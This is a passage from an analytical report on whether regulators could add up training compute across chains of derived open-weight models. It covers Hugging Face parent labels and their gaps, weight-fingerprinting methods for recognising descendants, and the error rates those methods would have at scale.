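Even honestly reported figures can be wrong. For R, the Commission's 30% margin is 2.16 × 10²³ FLOP in either direction, which is more than four steps the size of B. For the six-step chain, a reported 40% of R's compute could be anything from 22% to 74%. In the worst case, the chain could have passed a third of R's compute after three steps, and a regulator couldn't be certain of it until the tenth. The modifiers' errors would partly cancel if they were independent, but R's error would not, because every step is measured against the same figure.

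Differences in method can make this worse. Across 23 estimates that Erben and colleagues compared, compute calculated from hardware use differed from compute calculated from a model's size and data by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean. They would also let a provider leave smaller operations out of detailed tracking if these together use less than 20% of the total compute. That works inside one company, but on the chain, the first four steps make up 21% of the fourth model's total, and each modifier sees only their own 5% or 6% and could reasonably leave it out.

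Under the EU's rules, B's maker becomes a provider only if it can neither know nor estimate R's compute. If it knows R's compute, the limit is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens of further training, and B's trillion tokens are far below it. If it can neither know nor estimate the figure, the EU's fallback limit applies, which is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 700 billion tokens. B exceeds that limit, and would do so even if its maker had overestimated the modification's compute by 30%.

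R's parameter count, 8 billion, is public, so the outcome depends on whether its developer reveals how many tokens it was trained on. If the developer keeps the token count secret and nobody can estimate it, all six modifiers in the chain become providers, and each has to publish a summary of their training data. If the developer publishes the count, none of the six becomes a provider or has to publish a summary, and the chain becomes harder to trace.

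## Parent labels on Hugging Face and how complete they are

On Hugging Face, a model's recorded ancestry is mostly what the uploader entered. Someone who fine-tuned R would put R's owner and name in `base_model`, an optional field in the structured metadata at the top of the model card. Hugging Face then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge, but the uploader can override this with a second field, `base_model_relation`.

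The site turns these entries into searchable tags and uses them to draw a "model tree" on the model's page, which links the model to its parent and derivatives. The site doesn't compare models' weights, so missing or wrong entries make the tree incomplete or wrong. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which presents a tool for checking descent, describes the field as optional, unverified and often absent.

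Software fills in some of the labels, because many of the programming libraries used with the site add metadata to the card during upload. A parent's name can also appear in other files. An adapter's settings, for instance, normally include the name of the model it modifies. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the configuration file of a model called rockchatbot. The file contains the name of a Microsoft model, DialoGPT-small, which is presumably rockchatbot's parent.

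A derivative without a parent label looks just like a root model. This has mattered a little more since 28 May 2026, when Hugging Face added a switch that hides fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized versions from its list of models (*Filter Models page by Base Models only*, 2026). The switch presumably hides only labelled derivatives, so an unlabelled fine-tune of R would still be listed as an original.

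Model owners sometimes omit the parent label without meaning to hide anything. In *Add `base_model` to let HF make a link between the models*, Aarsen, a Hugging Face employee, proposes adding the parent's name to someone else's model card so that the site can place the model in a tree. The owners accepted the change and called the tree a "pretty cool feature", which suggests that they hadn't known about it.

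### How many models name a parent

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the newest count in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They looked for a parent in each model's tags and then in several other fields, including the adapter settings, so their figure might have been lower if they had used only `base_model` entries. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) give a rounder figure for early 2025 in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, a web page for looking up a model's derivatives, shows the highest share.

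| Count | Date | Models | Share with a labelled parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian Bots | undated | 886,925 | 38% |
| Horwitz and colleagues | early 2025 | over 1.5 million | under 30% |
| Wei and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | 2,556,240 | 29.4% |

Hugging Face had about 2.9 million models by July 2026, so the 38% is either old or based on only some of those models. The other two figures are consistent with each other and show no sign that labelling improved between early 2025 and early 2026.

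Horwitz and colleagues' direct statement about parents means that more than 70% of models name none. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the atlas as showing that more than 60% of models document no parent, but Horwitz and colleagues use "over 60%" for the share of models without any documentation and for the share of the atlas that is unknown. Their figure for missing documentation is doubtful, because elsewhere in the same paper they put the share of models without a card at over 50%, and Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of their 1.86 million models.

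The 70% figure includes root models, which have no parent to name, so it is not the share of derivatives that lack a label. Stalnaker's *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, a study of 760,460 models from July 2024, found more than 5,600 called "ppo-LunarLander-v2". These are small models that play a simple game, and beginners usually train them from scratch as an exercise. Other models with no recorded parent are probably derivatives. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) found that about 60% of models that handle both images and text have no recorded parent, but notes that many such models reuse an existing language model.

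Nobody knows what share of derivatives have a parent label, which is the share that matters for a running total of compute. In the February 2026 count, it would be 29% if every unlabelled model were a derivative, 45% if half of them were, and 62% if a quarter were.

Other text on the model page can fill some of the gaps. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that listed every model mentioned in the model cards of about 2,000 derivatives, most of them fine-tunes, with the metadata block removed. The list included the right parent for 54% of the derivatives. The researchers already knew the parents of all these models. The share could be lower for models whose parent field is empty, because people who leave it empty may also write less in the rest of the card.

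The type of relation is often missing too. In a set of 317,133 language models, Ajibode and colleagues found it blank for more than half. They trained a classifier to guess the type from a model's tags and configuration file, and the number of chains in which every step had a type rose from 31,795 to 131,788. A blank type matters less for a compute total than a blank parent, but it leaves open whether a step was a quantization, which takes almost no compute, or a fine-tune, which could have taken any amount.

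### Are popular models better labelled?

None of these studies compares parent labels on popular and unpopular models, and the evidence on whether popular models are better documented in general is mixed. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found no significant difference between the cards of more and less popular models on Hugging Face. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied 66,909 models and found that the popular ones had longer cards with more code examples and more links to papers. The 31 features they measured for each model did not include whether it named a parent.

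Some very popular derivatives had no parent label. In the atlas's dataset, published on Hugging Face with data up to March 2025, the parent is blank for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 million recent downloads, even though its name includes both its teacher, R1, and the Qwen family from which its weights came. The parent is also blank for R1, which had 3.2 million downloads and which DeepSeek built on its earlier model V3. R1's later training took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining, so the record was missing one of the largest known modification steps. This omission did little harm because DeepSeek made both models and says openly how they are related, but if another developer had made a modification of that size, there might be no other public trace of it.

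A regulator wouldn't need labels for most of the site. Wu and colleagues started from 2.67 million models and discarded those less than six months old or smaller than 300 MiB. Only 7% of the remaining 967,002 had at least two likes. The coverage figures count every abandoned experiment the same as a model with millions of downloads. Coverage might be quite different among large models, which are the ones that could come near a compute threshold.

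### How long the recorded chains are

Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from Hugging Face tags, which contain the parent's name and the type of relation. For most of their analysis, they used only fine-tunes and left out merges. This gave them 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune, 40,922 chains of two links and 10,965 chains of three.

Because each model in such a tree has only one parent, every chain of a given length ends at a different model. So about 21% of the labelled fine-tunes also had a recorded grandparent, and about 6% had a recorded great-grandparent. Roughly a quarter of the chains at each generation continue to the next. If that ratio held, about 200 of the 191,072 fine-tunes would end a chain of six. At that length, modifications the size of B's add up to more than a third of R's compute.

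Some recorded chains are much longer, and the ratio may not hold for them. Laufer and colleagues found models nearly 40 generations deep when they included other types of relation and used the first-listed parent of each merge. Horwitz and colleagues, who also counted all types, found that 55% of language models in the atlas were one step from a root and more than 5% were at least five steps away. Over 96% of image models were one step away.

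Some of the very long chains may come from one person. Horwitz and colleagues describe sequences in which someone uploads successive checkpoints from a single training run, and each upload counts as a generation. A chain of 40 such checkpoints could represent less compute than one step like B. Quantized copies hardly ever lengthen a chain, since more than 99% of them have no recorded derivatives.

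Missing labels bias all these figures towards short chains. If the third label in a chain of six steps is missing, the record shows a chain of two steps and an unrelated chain of three. Long chains are therefore more common than the trees suggest, but we can't tell from the trees by how much. Even so, few derivatives appear to be modified again. In the February 2026 data, Wei and colleagues found 29,286 models with both a recorded parent and recorded derivatives, which is under 5% of the models with a parent in their network.

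### What gets lost down the line

A running total of compute would need each modifier to pass on information from the one before, and Laufer and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this happens by itself. They found that a parent's model card is, on average, about twice as long as its child's, and that around 30% of derivatives have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Describing the training data or recording the number of tokens takes a person some effort, so these details are probably rarer further from the root model.

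The licence also differs between parent and child in about 15% of 320,065 recorded pairs, and most changes are from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses, such as making sexually explicit content. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often have Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't restrict what people use a model for. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

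*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with copyright notices, which even permissive licences require people to keep. Only 28% of models trained on datasets with a complete licence and notice kept the notice. Copying a notice takes a minute and is already legally required. Passing on compute figures would take the same people more work, so a rule requiring it would probably be followed no more often without some form of checking.

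### Labels that are wrong

Some parent labels are impossible because they make a model its own ancestor. In *remove base_model*, victor, a member of Hugging Face's staff, asks a model's owners to delete a label that named the model as its own parent, because it was "breaking the model tree". The owners agreed. Stalnaker found 675 models that listed themselves as parents, along with nine longer loops. A program that added up compute by following labels from child to parent would never finish on such a model. If it ignored the loop, it would treat the model as having no parent and leave the real parent's compute out of the total.

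Fewer than one model in a thousand has this problem, and the site could reject such entries automatically. A plausible but false label is harder to catch. In *docs*, a note on a change to one of their own model cards, Snider and Virgil explain that they had labelled a model in their Lemma family as a quantized version of its parent, when they had actually altered the weights in a way they class as fine-tuning. The model's files are in a format often used for quantized models, which may explain the mistake. Anyone who relied on the old label would have counted roughly zero compute for that step.

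The corrected lineage begins with Google's Gemma 4, followed by a copy under the developers' own name. They label this copy a fine-tune but describe it as a "namespace fork". If it was an unmodified copy, the step involved no training. Hugging Face's four relation types don't include unmodified copies, so uploaders have to choose an inaccurate type or leave the relation out.

Horwitz and colleagues also found models with a wrong quantization label and quantized models with none. They recommend identifying quantized models by the number format of their weights instead. That would show whether someone had quantized a model, but not whether they had fine-tuned it first.

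The names uploaders give for parents can also be ambiguous or out of date. Every model has a permanent identifier, but Stalnaker found no uploader who used it to refer to a parent. In 16,477 cases the uploader gave the parent's name without its owner, for example "roberta-base". That probably means the well-known model, but 39 other models had the same name. Another 596 models had been renamed since someone referred to them. The site redirects old names to new ones, though it is unclear for how long, or what happens if someone else takes the old name.

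### What a correct label leaves out

A correct label identifies the parent and perhaps the type of change, but not the compute. The model card's metadata has a field for the carbon emissions of training but none for FLOP, the number of tokens, or the compute inherited from earlier generations, so a modifier who wants to disclose these has to put them in the free text.

The label names a model but not a particular version of it. Developers sometimes replace the files under an existing name. If R's developer trained R further and uploaded the result under the same name, the labels of A and B would point to weights that neither model was built from. Keeping a running total would require knowing which version each modifier downloaded.

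Uploaders also don't have to prove that a parent label is correct, and the parent model's developer doesn't have to confirm it. An uploader can name a famous model as the parent to attract attention, or name a small model to hide that the real parent is a large one.

Labels can also point to models that are no longer on the site. Of 33,870 parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified as the start of a family, 1,612 were missing. One of them, an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, accounted for 3,038 broken references. The researchers could restore it to their graph by hand because its derivatives still carried its name. But when an owner deletes a model, its card is deleted too, along with any information there about how much training the model had.

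The parent field takes the name of a model on Hugging Face. If the parent exists only on another platform, such as the Chinese site ModelScope, the label has nothing to link to, although the uploader can mention the parent in the text. Other platforms may keep their own trees, and OpenCSG's *Model Tree* describes one of these. If someone downloads a model from one site and uploads a fine-tune of it to another, tracing the whole family requires both sites' trees and a way to tell that two entries refer to the same model.

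### The chance that a whole chain has labels

A cumulative total needs every label between a model and its root. Suppose 40% of modification steps have a label, which would fit the February 2026 count if about six in ten unlabelled models were derivatives. If each step has the same chance of a label regardless of the others, the chance that a chain of three steps is complete is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

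or 6.4%. For a chain of six steps, it is 0.4%. To have an even chance of a complete record for three steps, about 79% of steps would need labels.

One missing parent label can remove most of the total. If B's card doesn't name R, anyone who follows the labels up from a fine-tune of B will stop at B and count only its continued pretraining, 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The true total is 7.68 × 10²³ FLOP, sixteen times as much.

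The 6.4% is only a rough guide, because labels aren't independent. One person often makes several steps in a row and labels either all of them or none. People who work on the same family also tend to use the same software, which may or may not write the label for them. Horwitz and colleagues note that a few popular tools produce many of the merges and usually list the parents automatically, so a chain made with those tools is more likely than average to be fully labelled. In the most favourable case, 40% of three-step chains would have all their labels and the rest would have none. The true figure is probably between 6% and 40%, but it can't be measured from the labels, because a chain with missing labels doesn't show up as a chain.

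## Recognising a descendant from its weights

If a model card names no parent, an outsider can often find one by comparing the model's weights with those of likely ancestors. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only a little, whereas models pretrained separately start from different random numbers and end up with weights that have almost nothing in common, even if the models have the same design and similar abilities.

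### Why a descendant resembles its parent

The simplest comparison puts all of a model's weights in one long list, always in the same order, and treats the list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, compare two such arrows by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

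Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose R had only four weights, (5, −2, 1, 4), and a fine-tune changed the third from 1 to 2. The products add up to 47 and the lengths are √46 and √49, so the similarity is 47 / (6.78 × 7), or about 0.99. The weights of an unrelated model, (2, 4, −5, 1), are similar in size to R's and also have length √46, but the products add up to only 1, so the similarity is 1/46, or about 0.02.

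An unrelated model could easily get a high score by luck if there were only four weights, but with billions of weights the positive and negative products cancel almost completely. Two random lists of 7 billion numbers would typically have a similarity of about 0.00001.

Zeng and colleagues measured ten descendants of Meta's LLaMA-7B, including some whose makers had continued its pretraining in Chinese. Their similarity to LLaMA-7B ranged from 0.9958 to 0.9998. Four models of the same size that developers had trained from scratch, including Meta's LLaMA 2, scored between 0.0095 and 0.0151. These scores are higher than chance would give, presumably because a few kinds of weight tend to be positive in every model.

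If all the vectors are scaled to length 1, the distance between two of them is √(2 − 2cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. The ten descendants are between 0.02 and 0.09 from LLaMA-7B and the unrelated models are about 1.4 from it, so even the most heavily changed descendant is about fifteen times closer to LLaMA-7B than an unrelated model is.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to push a fine-tune further from its parent by training Alpaca, a LLaMA descendant, with an added penalty for similarity to LLaMA. Alpaca normally averaged 63% on a set of benchmarks. The average fell to 40% at a similarity of 0.97, and to 33% at 0.87, which is not much better than guessing. This shows only that one forced way of moving a model away from its parent ruins it. Long ordinary training might move a model a good deal further without harming it.

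### Other things to measure

Cosine similarity works only on two models with the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so it fails if someone has removed or widened layers. Other methods reduce each model to a shorter description, which an outsider can compare with another model's even when their designs differ.

A model processes text through a series of layers, each with four attention matrices, which are tables of weights that control how the model draws on earlier tokens. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix. A model with 48 layers has 48 values for each of the four types of matrix, and each set of values forms a curve from the first layer to the last. To compare two models, they rescale the curves to a common mean and spread and calculate the correlation between corresponding curves.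 If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curves to fit.

The curves hardly changed when NVIDIA fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and they stayed similar when the Qwen developers converted a small dense model into a mixture of experts. Yoon and colleagues don't claim the method is reliable for models with fewer than a billion parameters, because smaller matrices give noisier estimates.

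Yoon and colleagues report that most pairs of models in their comparison have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, got much higher figures when they applied the method to 27 pairs of independently trained models. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7 and six above 0.9, with a maximum of 0.956 for Llama 2 and a DeepSeek model. Five scored above 0.927, the figure on which Yoon and colleagues based their claim that Huawei had derived its Pangu model from one of Alibaba's, so a score of 0.93 on its own is weak evidence of descent. The 20 pairs with a shared base all scored at least 0.997, so the method can still pick out ordinary fine-tunes if the threshold is high enough.

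Chen and colleagues prefer a measurement based on singular values, which are the amounts by which a matrix stretches its input in different directions. For each matrix, they take the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which they call Trace, and compare the resulting curves across layers. The comparison gave 0.999 or above when they quantized a model to 4 bits, zeroed up to 30% of its weights, or merged two models with the same base.

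Trace is more similar to the earlier method than it seems. The sum of the squared singular values always equals the sum of the squared weights. If the weights in a matrix average close to zero, as they usually do, Trace is their standard deviation multiplied by a constant, and multiplying by a constant doesn't change a correlation. The two methods should therefore give nearly the same answer for any one type of matrix. Yet Llama 2 and the DeepSeek model score 0.956 by one and 0.36 by the other. Trace also covers the feed-forward matrices, the other main part of each layer, and the gap presumably comes from those or from the way the scores are combined. Anyone using either number in a dispute would first have to explain the gap.

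Comparing the directions of greatest stretch, as well as the amounts, gives a finer measurement. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 52,000 examples lowered Chen and colleagues' score for this comparison from 1 to 0.889. But quantizing a different model to 4 bits, without any training, lowered it to 0.357, so a low score doesn't mean the model was trained a lot.

Chen and colleagues also want a fingerprint to recognise models from the same series, such as the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and they consider it a strength of Trace that such pairs tend to score higher than unrelated pairs. This is a drawback when adding up compute, because developers mostly pretrain the sizes in a series separately, and one model's compute is then not part of the other's total. Two Pythia models of different sizes scored 0.93 on Trace, which reflects a shared training recipe.

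### Which modifications are hardest to recognise

*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compares language models that differ in size and vocabulary. It describes what each layer does in terms of the tokens the two models share, then measures the angle between their sets of layers. The angle is 0° for identical models and close to 90° for unrelated ones.

| Relationship | Pairs | Median angle |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantized copy and original | 1 | 1.1° |
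| Fine-tune and parent | 59 | 8.1° |
| Merge and one of its parents | 32 | 8.4° |
| 4-bit quantized copy and original | 1 | 14.8° |
| Narrowed model and original | 3 | 60.5° |
| Continued pretraining and parent | 9 | 82.6° |
| Layers or units removed, then distillation | 2 | 89.7° |
| Independent models from different developers | 2,625 | 89.8° |

This order is awkward for a cumulative-compute rule. Quantized copies and light fine-tunes add almost nothing to a total and are easy to match with their parents, whereas continued pretraining can add a great deal and leaves a much fainter resemblance. That resemblance is still useful, because unrelated pairs lie so close to 89.8° that a gap of several degrees is some evidence that two models are related. But the median for continued pretraining is based on only nine pairs and could be anywhere from about 65° to 89°.

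Ritch also ran the method on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs from *AWM* (2026), a later fingerprint by Zeng, who was also first author on *HuRef*. The usual measure is the share of related pairs that a method finds while wrongly matching no more than 1% of the unrelated ones. With 90 unrelated pairs, 1% is less than one pair, so no false matches are allowed. AWM found 100% of the related pairs, Spanner 97%, Trace 67% and plain cosine similarity 43%. Plain cosine did badly partly because the set includes models whose makers had changed the parent's shape. AWM had an advantage because its own developers put the set together.

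The test set may list the wrong parent for one of the two pairs that Spanner missed. Its documentation lists Qwen2.5-7B as the parent of an NVIDIA reasoning model, but the model's own card lists a much smaller model from DeepSeek, which suggests that lineage is hard to establish even for researchers who build tests for it.

In a separate check of 101 parent labels on Hugging Face, Ritch found two models that had essentially no resemblance to their labelled parent. Several others resembled their labelled parent but were much closer to another model. Eight models from one project were labelled as derived from Qwen3-1.7B, which is a further trained version of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Their weights differed from Qwen3-1.7B by about 9.5%, but from the Base model by only 0.09%. Ritch does not call the labels wrong, but if the closer match is the real parent, anyone who followed the labels would count training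 that the eight models never inherited.

### Tests with a known error rate

None of these similarity scores comes with a p-value, which here would be the chance of seeing at least as close a match if the two models began from independently chosen random weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces tests that calculate one.

The faster tests compare the hidden units in each layer. A layer contains thousands of units, each with its own row of weights. These rows are random at the start of training, so there is no reason for unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in another. The tests pair each unit in the first model with a similar one in the second, choosing the pairs to maximise overall similarity. Unit 17's partner could be any unit if the models are unrelated, but it is usually unit 17 if one model is a descendant of the other or both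 have the same parent. The tests measure how well the pairing preserves the original order, convert this into a p-value for each layer, and combine the p-values across layers.

The p-value is exact if the training method treats all units alike regardless of their position, as standard methods do. Only one of the two models has to meet this condition, so a developer who knows how their own model was trained can test someone else's without trusting its maker. The chance of a false match is then no higher than the p-value.

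Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. For the related pairs they list in detail, the faster tests gave p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for a computer's standard number format.

One of those models, Llemma, is relevant to the one-third criterion. It is a fine-tune of Code Llama, which is itself a fine-tune of Llama 2. According to Zhu and colleagues, the training added since Llama 2 comes to 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. The added compute therefore exceeded a third of Llama 2's after only two steps, and the test still recognised Llama 2 as the root. This result is more encouraging about recognising heavily modified models than the angles in the table are, although the test applies only to models with the same design. Zhu and colleagues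 have a second test for models with different designs. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread about as evenly as real p-values would be.

To check that similar training alone doesn't produce a match, researchers trained two models with the same design on the same data, but with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. The exact tests found no sign of a relationship between the models at any of four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens.

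Two developers may start from the same random weights, for instance by running the same software with the same settings, and then train separately. The test may correctly show that their models are not independent, but neither model has inherited any compute from the other, since generating random numbers takes almost none. Traces of the starting weights can persist through training, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite a method called SeedPrints that looks for them. The trace mostly fades in Spanner, where Ritch compared two Pythia training runs that began from identical weights. The angle between them grew to 22° after 512 steps, 84° after 4,000 and 89° by the end.

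Developers can also insert a mark on purpose. *ImF* (2025) distinguishes these injected fingerprints from the intrinsic kind that ordinary training leaves behind. The developer trains the model to give a particular response to a secret trigger, then later tries the trigger on suspected copies. This is useful to an owner who wants to prove a claim, but less useful for tracing whole families, because it works only for models whose developers inserted a mark before release and are willing to check for it.

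### modelDNA, a tool that combines several signals

Most of these methods exist as research code that reads complete models. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA, released in July 2026, is meant for anyone with a laptop. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it downloads a sample of 100 to 300 MB instead of the whole model of about 15 GB, which takes around two minutes.

The program can sample a model's weights without downloading the whole file because the usual file format begins with an index of where each matrix is stored, and Hugging Face allows downloads of selected parts of a file. For each large matrix, the program reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights. It chooses their positions based on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the positions are the same in any two models of the same shape. The cosine similarity between the two samples is a good estimate of the similarity between the full matrices.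 The method also works on many quantized files. A 4-bit copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

modelDNA calculates four kinds of signal from the samples: the cosine, the layer-by-layer standard deviations, a comparison of the small lists of scaling factors and offsets in each layer, and the 32 largest singular values in every fourth layer. A statistical model combines these into a probability that the model descends from a given base. If a signal is unavailable, the program fills in the average for unrelated pairs, which makes a match less likely. modelDNA compares each model with a database of 37 base models and returns one of eight verdicts. The last column of the table adds what each verdict would mean for a running total of compute.

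| Verdict | Meaning | Consequence for the compute total |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | same weights as a base | the base's total |
| Quantized copy | same weights in fewer bits | the base's total, near enough |
| Fine-tune | moderately changed weights | the base's total plus an unknown, usually small amount |
| Same lineage | more heavily changed weights | the base's total plus an unknown, possibly large amount |
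| Likely merge | matches bases from different families | needs every parent |
| Same family, unresolved | suggestive or tied evidence | root uncertain |
| No match | resembles none of the 37 bases | unknown, unless the model is itself a root |
| Insufficient | too little usable evidence | unknown |

The tool reports a match only if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it labels the evidence suggestive. It also does not choose between two closely related bases that fit about equally well, as when a fine-tune matches both version 0.1 and version 0.3 of Mistral 7B.

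Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on LineageBench, a set of 15 derivatives whose parents are confirmed by the developers' own documentation. For each of the 13 derivatives they scored, the tool ranked the right parent first out of eight candidates, with a probability of at least 0.94. They also compared 107 pairs of models from different families, and the highest probability was 0.66. This contradicts their statement that no result fell between 0.50 and 0.90, though the tool would not have reported that pair as a match.

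Bin Adil and Aamir left two derivatives out of the score. One was a quantized copy in a format that the tool can't fully read, and the tool abstained. The other was SOLAR, whose makers had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48. The tool returned "no match" and noted that the layer counts differed. Bin Adil and Aamir regard this as an honest result, which is fair as a description of the tool, but a regulator who read only the verdict would mistake a derivative for an original.

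### From a hundred comparisons to a hundred million

Finding no false matches in 107 comparisons is weak evidence about the accuracy of a tool that someone might run on millions of models. If the true rate of false matches is p, the chance of seeing none in 107 independent comparisons is (1 − p)¹⁰⁷, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.8%. By the usual standard, the result is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. The uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests, because the 107 pairs come from only about twenty models and aren't independent. By the same reasoning, 13 correct matches out of 13 are compatible with a tool that misses one derivative in five.

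Comparing each of the roughly 2.9 million models on Hugging Face with all 37 bases takes about 107 million comparisons. A false-match rate of 1% would produce roughly a million false matches.

That is a worst case. Most models on the site are not language models, and a tool can immediately rule out many bases whose design doesn't match the model's. Ritch counted 441,895 models with a text-generation tag on 23 November 2026. If an average of three of the 37 bases match each model's design, the same 1% rate would produce about 13,000 false matches.

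Whether 13,000 is a lot depends on where the tool is used. Among models openly described as fine-tunes, nearly every match would be correct, because nearly all of them have a parent to find. But suppose 1,000 models are said to be trained from scratch, and ten of their makers are wrong or lying. With three candidate bases per model and a 1% error rate, the tool would flag about 29 of the 990 models that were trained from scratch, plus the other ten if it missed none. About three out of four flags would then be false, rising to 97 out of 100 if all 37 bases were candidates.

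These sums assume that errors are independent, which is probably wrong. If a tool wrongly matches one root model with another, it is likely to make the same mistake for thousands of fine-tunes of that root. Such clustered errors are bad for the families concerned but easier to find and correct. Checking the root models against one another would catch many of them.

The exact tests can avoid the base-rate problem where they apply. At a threshold of one in a trillion, 107 million comparisons would produce about 0.0001 false matches. A regulator could therefore use a small sample of the weights to find candidates, then confirm them with an exact test on the full weights. Errors could still arise from causes that a p-value doesn't cover, such as a shared random start or a mistake in the software.

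Cost is not the main obstacle. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters takes about 17 hours on one rented machine and costs $30, excluding downloads. At three cents a model, preparing every text-generation model on the site for comparison with a short list of roots would cost about $13,000, if the models averaged 8 billion parameters. Full downloads, at 15 GB each, would total 6.6 million GB. Downloading only a 300 MB sample of each model would reduce this to about 130,000 GB.

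### The cost of a false accusation

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error a lineage tool can make, worse than missing a derivative. At most, modelDNA reports that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a base, and it shows the scores that unrelated models typically get alongside. It flags a contradiction only if the evidence clearly contradicts the parent a model's maker has claimed, never because the maker hasn't named one. Anyone can repeat the comparison, since the weights, the database and the code are public.

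These precautions suit a public tool, whose users may post the result on social media within minutes. Calling a model a disguised copy can badly damage a small developer, who may have no good way to answer. A company that trained its model from scratch should have logs and saved checkpoints to prove it, but a student or hobbyist may have kept nothing.

Under a compute rule, a false match could also add the wrong root's compute to a model's total. If that root used more compute than the real one, the calculated total may pass a threshold that the true total is far below. Under the one-third criterion, the same mistake would favour the modifier. A modifier of R can use up to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP without becoming a provider, but if a regulator mistook R for a model with ten times its compute, the limit would be ten times higher.

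The tolerable error rate depends on what a regulator does with a match. If the regulator only writes to ask the maker where the model came from, some false matches are acceptable, because most honest makers can answer in a sentence. A fine would need much stronger evidence, preferably from an exact test and a second method that uses a different signal. The absence of a match proves little if the maker has a reason to hide the model's origin, because deliberate alteration can defeat published fingerprints, including some that researchers had thought robust.

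When a tool with a strict threshold fails to match a derivative to its family, the derivative's total omits the root's compute, just as it does when a parent label is missing. A tool designed to avoid accusing anyone unfairly will therefore tend to make cumulative totals too low, and if Ritch's angles are typical, it will do so most often for the models with the most added training.

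## Working out which model came first

Similar weights show that two models are related but not which came first, because similarity is symmetric. If an investigator mistakes B for the parent of R, B becomes the root of the family and its total omits R's compute, just as it does when B's parent label is missing. Similarity also doesn't distinguish a model's child from its sibling. A and B are similar because both come from R, but an investigator who mistook A for a fine-tune of B would wrongly add the compute of B's continued pretraining to A's total.

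### Distances, outliers and the best tree

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) presents MoTHer, a method meant to recover whole family trees from weights alone, including which model in each linked pair is the parent. It first calculates the distance between each pair of models, averaged over the layers. In a tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models.

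For direction they use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight, μ is the average weight in the layer and E means the average over the layer. The fourth power makes outliers count heavily. Kurtosis rose almost steadily during broad pretraining and fell during fine-tuning on narrow tasks, so in a family of fine-tunes the model with higher kurtosis should be older.

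MoTHer then gives every possible arrow a score, which is the distance between the two models plus a penalty if kurtosis suggests the opposite direction. A standard algorithm finds the lowest-scoring set of arrows that connects all the models and gives every model except the root exactly one parent.

Some likely mistakes in identifying a model's parent hardly affect a compute total. Suppose A and B are both fine-tuned from R. A's weights are 1 unit from R's, and B's are 10 units from R's in an unrelated direction. B is then 10 units from R and 10.05 from A, so a little noise could make B look like a child of A. A's fine-tuning took little compute, so wrongly adding it to B's total would barely change that total.

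Horwitz and colleagues built a test collection of more than 500 models, mostly image classifiers. The main tests used four sets of 105 models, and each set contained five trees of three generations. A link counted as correct only if both the pair and the direction were right. MoTHer got 100% of the links right when the models used LoRA with adapters of varying sizes, 96% when the adapters were all the same size, and 94% with full fine-tuning. For a mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning, the paper gives two different figures, 83% and 90%. Accuracy was 79% on a tree with five generations. On five published versions of Stable Diffusion, MoTHer got all but one link right.

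To use the method, investigators need to know what kind of training each model received. The Stable Diffusion versions had further broad training, so the researchers reversed the kurtosis rule for them. This is a problem for a rule that adds up compute, because B also came from broad further training. If an investigator mistook B for an ordinary fine-tune, the kurtosis rule could identify B as the parent of R.

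MoTHer did much worse on real language models. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 176 models from 16 families on Hugging Face. Kurtosis gave the right direction for 74.4% of parent-child pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and MoTHer found the root of only three families.

### What upload dates add

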